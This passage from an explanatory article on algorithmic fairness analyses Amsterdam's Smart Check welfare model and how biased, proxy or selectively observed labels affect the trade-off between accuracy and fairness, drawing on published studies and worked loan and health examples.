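The model probably flagged too many applications because its cutoff was too low. More than half of the training records were positive, so the scores were too high for ordinary applicants, as they are after class balancing. If the training records differed from ordinary applications only in their share of positives, and the true base rate was 7%, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application merited investigation, and requiring a 56% chance would have taken a cutoff of about 0.94. Lighthouse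 Reports also concludes that the cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A different cutoff might also have changed the gap between the groups, since two groups can have similar shares of wrongful flags at one cutoff and different shares at another, but the published totals cover only the cutoff in use.

All these figures are less certain because the labels are noisy. A flag counts as wrong only if a member of staff decides that it was. If reviewers cleared Dutch applicants more readily than non-Dutch applicants with similar files, Dutch applicants would seem to be wrongly flagged more often, whether caseworkers or a model had flagged them. That would fit the caseworkers' results and the pilot, but it fits the trial less well, because staff also reviewed the flags there and the first model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. To separate the model's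 bias from the reviewers', the city would need people to judge the same files without knowing the applicants' nationality.

Chance could also explain some of the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 13 even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged 25% of men, the same relative difference would arise by chance only about one time in 70. Lighthouse Reports gives no comparable figure for the nationality gap in the pilot.

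The earlier results have the same weakness. The smallest group that would produce the published percentages for non-Dutch applicants has 345 people, of whom the model wrongly flagged 61. With a sample of that size, the margin of error around 17.7% gives a range of about 14% to 22%, which just reaches the Dutch figure of 13.7%. The gap the city set out to close may therefore have been partly noise, but the 18-point gap in false positive rates is too large to dismiss as noise.

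When Amsterdam reran the analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test records, and its results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found the two sets of results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

### The city's response

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. Some of the team had wanted another year to test and refine the model. Caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves, although the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

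The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, lists existing safeguards: a second person checks every decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about religion or origin. It gives no figures on wrongful flags, only a note to its writers that they might refer to the Smart Check analysis.

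Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register lists the model, under the name *Researchworthiness*, as out of use. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes a claim from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

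## What if the recorded base rates are wrong?

If the recorded base rates are wrong, part of the conflict between accuracy and equal benefit may exist only in the records. Suppose a lender's records show a gap in repayment rates between two groups that are in fact equally likely to repay. If the lender treats the groups as equal, it seems to lose accuracy when it checks its decisions against those records, but more of its decisions are correct. If the gap is real, treating the groups as equal lowers both measured and actual accuracy. The records are often consistent with either possibility.

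### Three faults in the records

Labels are biased when the people who record outcomes treat groups differently. In the COMPAS data, where being rated high-risk is a burden, Chouldechova's base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants include only reoffenders who were caught. Even with equal true rates, this gap would appear if police caught white reoffenders 24% less often than Black reoffenders. Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" label could be biased too.

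A proxy label measures something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients have less access to care, their costs understate their illness, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Recording costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because even correct costs can underestimate need.

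Selective observation means outcomes are known only for some people, such as those police stopped, a bank lent to or a clinic screened. Bargh and colleagues give the example of Dutch checks on whether students were entitled to their grants, where being selected is a burden. In the loan example, 84.1% of group A's borrowers and 79.9% of group B's repay under the most accurate rule. A lender that knew only its own borrowers would see a gap of about 4 percentage points in repayment rates, but the gap among all applicants is 20 points.

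### How under-recording creates or hides a gap

Suppose a share ν of a group's true positives enter the records as negatives. Then:

recorded base rate = true base rate × (1 − ν)

The table applies this to group B and assumes that group A's records are correct. The positive decision, a loan or medical care, is a benefit in both cases.

| | True base rates, A and B | B's positives recorded as negatives | Recorded base rates, A and B | Effect |
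|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50% and 50% | 40% | 50% and 30% | Creates a gap |
| Illness | 10% and 13.5% | 26% | 10% and 10% | Hides a gap |
| Illness | 10% and 13.5% | 48% | 10% and 7% | Reverses a gap |

The loan example's entire base-rate gap could therefore come from mislabeling two in five of B's repayers.

### When a fairer rule is also more accurate

In that first case, half of each group would repay, but every applicant in B has a recorded chance of repayment that is only 60% of the true one. A lender that requires a recorded chance of 50% therefore requires a true chance of 83% from applicants in B, which raises B's cutoff on the signal to 1.80.

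| Rule | Cutoffs, A and B | Approved, A and B | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 1.00 and 1.80 | 50.0% and 30.6% | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| Most accurate on the records under parity | 1.26 and 1.26 | 43.8% and 43.8% | 77.9% | 83.4% |
| Most accurate in fact | 1.00 and 1.00 | 50.0% and 50.0% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

Ranking the rules by recorded labels reverses their true order, so a lender that tests its rules on its own records would reject the best one.

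Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found the same reversal in experiments. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they generated synthetic data in which the true labels were unrelated to group. They also used the COMPAS records, treating recorded reoffending as the truth and altering some labels to imitate bias. They trained classifiers on the biased labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and this advantage grew as the labels became more biased.

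The result depends on the assumption that the true base rates are the same, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal." COMPAS does not meet this assumption, so they removed records from the test data until it did. When they left the real gap in base rates in place, fairness at first lowered accuracy even on the true labels, and it helped only once the added bias was large enough. They acknowledge that their result can look circular, since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness brings a classifier closer to it. They reply that a random classifier is also fair, so fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy.

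*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also tested selective observation, by making positives from the protected group rarer in the training data while mislabeling 20% of cases. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Two fair methods that relied on statistics from the training data, including Kamiran and Calders's weights, overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A new method measured parity on separate, unlabeled data and selected the two groups at nearly equal rates. But the researchers had generated that data without selection bias, which a NeurIPS reviewer called a critical limitation because it is not obvious where a real decision-maker would find such data.

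*ABCFair* (2024) reports a test of fairness methods on school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels, where a prediction of good performance would be a benefit. Methods trained on the biased labels lost accuracy on those labels but gained it on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who compares methods only on biased labels, as is usual, could choose the wrong one.

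### When can a constraint recover the best rule?

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a lender with biased records can still find the best possible rule by requiring equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates. They consider hiring or lending, where selection is a benefit. They assume that group A's records are correct, but that group B's records leave out some people and show a share ν of the remaining positives as negatives.

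The constraint works because the mislabeling of B's positives is random. Those who keep their correct label are still typical of all B's positives, so the lender can measure B's true positive rate correctly. Without the constraint, refusing everyone in B may look like the most accurate policy. The constraint would require the lender to refuse everyone in A too, where the records show how many good applicants it would lose.

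Let r be B's share of the population, e the error rate of the best rule, and b₊ and b₋ the shares of B's positives and negatives that remain in the records. The best rule beats refusing everyone if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e) × b₊ × (1 − 2ν) − e × b₋] > 0

A similar condition ensures that it beats approving everyone. Both conditions hold, however severe the bias, if group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

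Other methods recover the best rule from fewer kinds of bias:

| Method | Some of B's positives missing | Some of B's positives mislabeled | Both, with negatives possibly missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the condition above | Yes, under the condition above | Yes, under both conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the condition above | No | No |
| Reweighting B to A's base rate | Yes | Yes | No |

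Reweighting can fail when two errors in the records cancel out in the base rate. Suppose group B has 200 positives and 600 negatives. If 400 negatives are missing and 100 positives are mislabeled as negatives, the records show 100 positives among 400 people. The recorded base rate is 25%, the same as the true one, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the people who deserve selection are recorded as negatives.

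The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both groups must have the same true base rate, and the best rule must be wrong equally often in each. The rule's errors must also be spread evenly, so that everyone it selects has the same chance of being positive and nobody is a borderline case. The loan example has many borderline cases. There, equal opportunity and parity both give a cutoff of 1.26, which recovers most but not all of the lost accuracy.

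Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax the requirement that errors be evenly spread. They let the chance of error vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit under 50%. For other data, they let the classifier abstain on uncertain cases, which leaves borderline applicants for someone else to decide. They also show that recovery can fail when the same bias distorts the data repeatedly.

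They disagree with Blum and Stangl about statistical parity, which Blum and Stangl consider inadequate under every kind of bias they study. If half of B's positives are missing, a perfect rule selects a smaller share of B's records than of A's, so parity on those records excludes it. But mislabeling removes nobody. The best rule still selects equal shares of both groups, and Sharma and Deshpande's condition for parity then reduces to the same one as for equal opportunity:

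2 × r × ν × (1 − e) < 1 − 2e

The evidence on reweighting is mixed too. *How to be fair?* (2024), which revisits the experiments by Wick and colleagues, concludes that reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias. Blum and Stangl's more favourable result relies on errors being evenly spread. Suppose 30% of each group in the loan example would repay, but the records mislabel 40% of B's repayers. The lender would set B's cutoff at 2.23 without weights and 1.55 with weights that bring B up to A's recorded rate. The right cutoff is 1.42, so the weights correct most of the error in the cutoff.

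### When the features are at fault

Records can also describe one group less clearly than another. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the trade-off to this difference. They assume that the labels are correct and that both groups have a base rate of 50%. They measure how well the features separate positives from negatives using Chernoff information, which approximates how fast errors become rarer as the classes move apart. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

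separability = (difference between the means)² ÷ 8

In their example, passing an exam is a benefit, and qualified people average 4 on it in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group, which gives a separability of 2, and 1 in the disadvantaged group, which gives 1.125. The percentages below follow from these averages.

| Rule | Cutoff | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass | Accuracy |
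|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group, most accurate | 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Disadvantaged group, most accurate | 2.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Disadvantaged group, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 90.9% |

(The paper gives the disadvantaged group's best cutoff as 1.5, but averages of 1 and 4 imply 2.5.)

Equal opportunity lowers accuracy in the disadvantaged group by 2.4 points. Dutta and colleagues then imagine ideal data in which that group's unqualified members also average 0. With those data, the cutoff of 2.0 would be both fair and the most accurate. They prove that such ideal data always exist.

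The existence of such ideal data is weak evidence about the real world, though. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets of ideal data can make the same rule optimal. They suggest choosing the set closest to the actual data, but nothing guarantees that the closest set is true. Their explanation also leaves out base rates. In the loan example, separability is 0.5 in both groups, yet the most accurate rule still approves 84% of A's repayers and 72% of B's.

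They advise collecting more information about the group that the features describe poorly. A new feature helps if it adds information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their example, a second exam would raise accuracy under equal opportunity from 90.9% to 92.7% if the disadvantaged group's qualified members averaged 2 on it and its unqualified members averaged 1. An employer could get such information by interviewing applicants instead of rejecting them on their CVs.

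### Which criteria depend on the labels?

Equalized odds compares people with the same true label, so an auditor who has the wrong labels compares the wrong people. If some positives are recorded as negatives, the false positive rate that the auditor measures is:

recorded FPR = (share of recorded negatives who are truly negative) × FPR + (share who are truly positive) × TPR

In the earlier loan example, half of each group would repay, but the records mislabel 40% of B's repayers as defaulters. A common cutoff of 1.00 is the most accurate rule and satisfies equalized odds. But two in seven of B's recorded defaulters would repay, and the lender approves most of them. Using these records, the auditor finds a false positive rate of 16% in A and 35% in B, and concludes that the lender is too generous to B's defaulters. If the lender tried to correct this, it would move away from the most accurate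 rule.

Predictive parity and calibration have the same weakness because they too compare decisions or scores with recorded outcomes. Bargh and colleagues distinguish between labels such as repayment, which can be objective, and past human decisions such as hiring, which may be discriminatory. They advise caution with any measure that relies on such decisions.

Statistical parity depends only on each group's selection rate, so it needs no labels. But a decision-maker who adopts it to improve accuracy is assuming something about the true base rates, because perfect decisions would satisfy parity only if those rates were equal. If B's recorded base rate of 30% is correct, parity lowers the lender's accuracy from 85.1% to 82.4%. If B's true rate is 50% and the records mislabel two in five of B's repayers, parity raises accuracy from 80.6% to 83.4%. The possible loss and gain are almost equal,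 and the lender's records may not show which one to expect.

### Postpartum depression

Doubt about the base rate can change which group a fairness method helps. With postpartum depression, for example, a positive prediction is a benefit because it can lead to care. Ionescu and colleagues report that US mothers from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated, so the records may miss many of their cases. Even models adjusted for bias rated non-Hispanic white patients as higher risk. Whether the true rates differ is debated.

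In the reweighting simulations, Kamiran and Calders's weights harmed a minority that made up a fifth of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Suppose these are the true rates of postpartum depression, but 48% of the minority's cases go unrecorded, so its recorded rate is 7%. The weights then raise the minority's log-odds by 0.32, and the clinic finds more of the minority's cases.

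Even then, the weights correct less than half of the error. Under-recording lowered the minority's log-odds by about 0.7, and the weights are set to match the overall recorded rate of 9.4%, which is below the minority's true rate of 13.5%. Ionescu and colleagues used accurate labels in their simulations, so their estimates of harm apply only when the records are right.

### How analysts test the labels

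The most convincing test compares the label with a better measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same risk score and looked for signs of uncontrolled illness, which do not depend on spending in the same way. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new label reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

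Without a better measure, an analyst can look for people whose features do not fit their label. In the mislabeled loan records, B's recorded defaulters have an average signal of 0.57, compared with 0 for A's, because they include mislabeled repayers. But the same pattern would appear if the labels were correct and the signal was higher for B's defaulters than for A's, as exam scores are for unqualified people in Dutta and colleagues' disadvantaged group. To conclude that the labels are wrong, the analyst needs other evidence that the signal relates to repayment in the same way in both groups.

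Missing people are harder to detect. Suppose half of B would repay, but a random 57% of its repayers never entered the records. The recorded base rate would be 30%, and the signals of B's recorded repayers and defaulters would look exactly as they do in the original loan example. No test using only these records could distinguish missing repayers from a true base rate of 30%.

To learn about people it usually refuses, a lender has to approve some of them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that the lender can choose them at random and then weight each borrower by 1 divided by their chance of approval. A borrower from a category that the lender approves 2% of the time counts as 50 people. This corrects the estimate on average, but a few repayments or defaults can change it a lot. The lender also has to accept more defaults while it learns.

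Some methods correct for label bias instead of testing for it. Jiang and Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), assume that a biased person or institution altered labels that were originally fair. They weight the examples, without changing the labels, so that training has the same effect as training on the original labels. As with the "we're all equal" assumption, the correction is only as good as the belief about what the unbiased labels looked like. *Don't Throw it Away!* defines labels as biased whenever they are statistically related to the group, so under its definition every recorded base-rate gap would be evidence of bias.

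Ionescu and colleagues (2026) advise practitioners to judge whether the labels reflect true need before reweighting, but they offer no test for this. An analyst who cannot tell can at least calculate how much under-recording would explain the gap, as with the 24% difference in arrests for COMPAS. The analyst can then ask people who know the courts, clinics or banks whether an error of that size is plausible.
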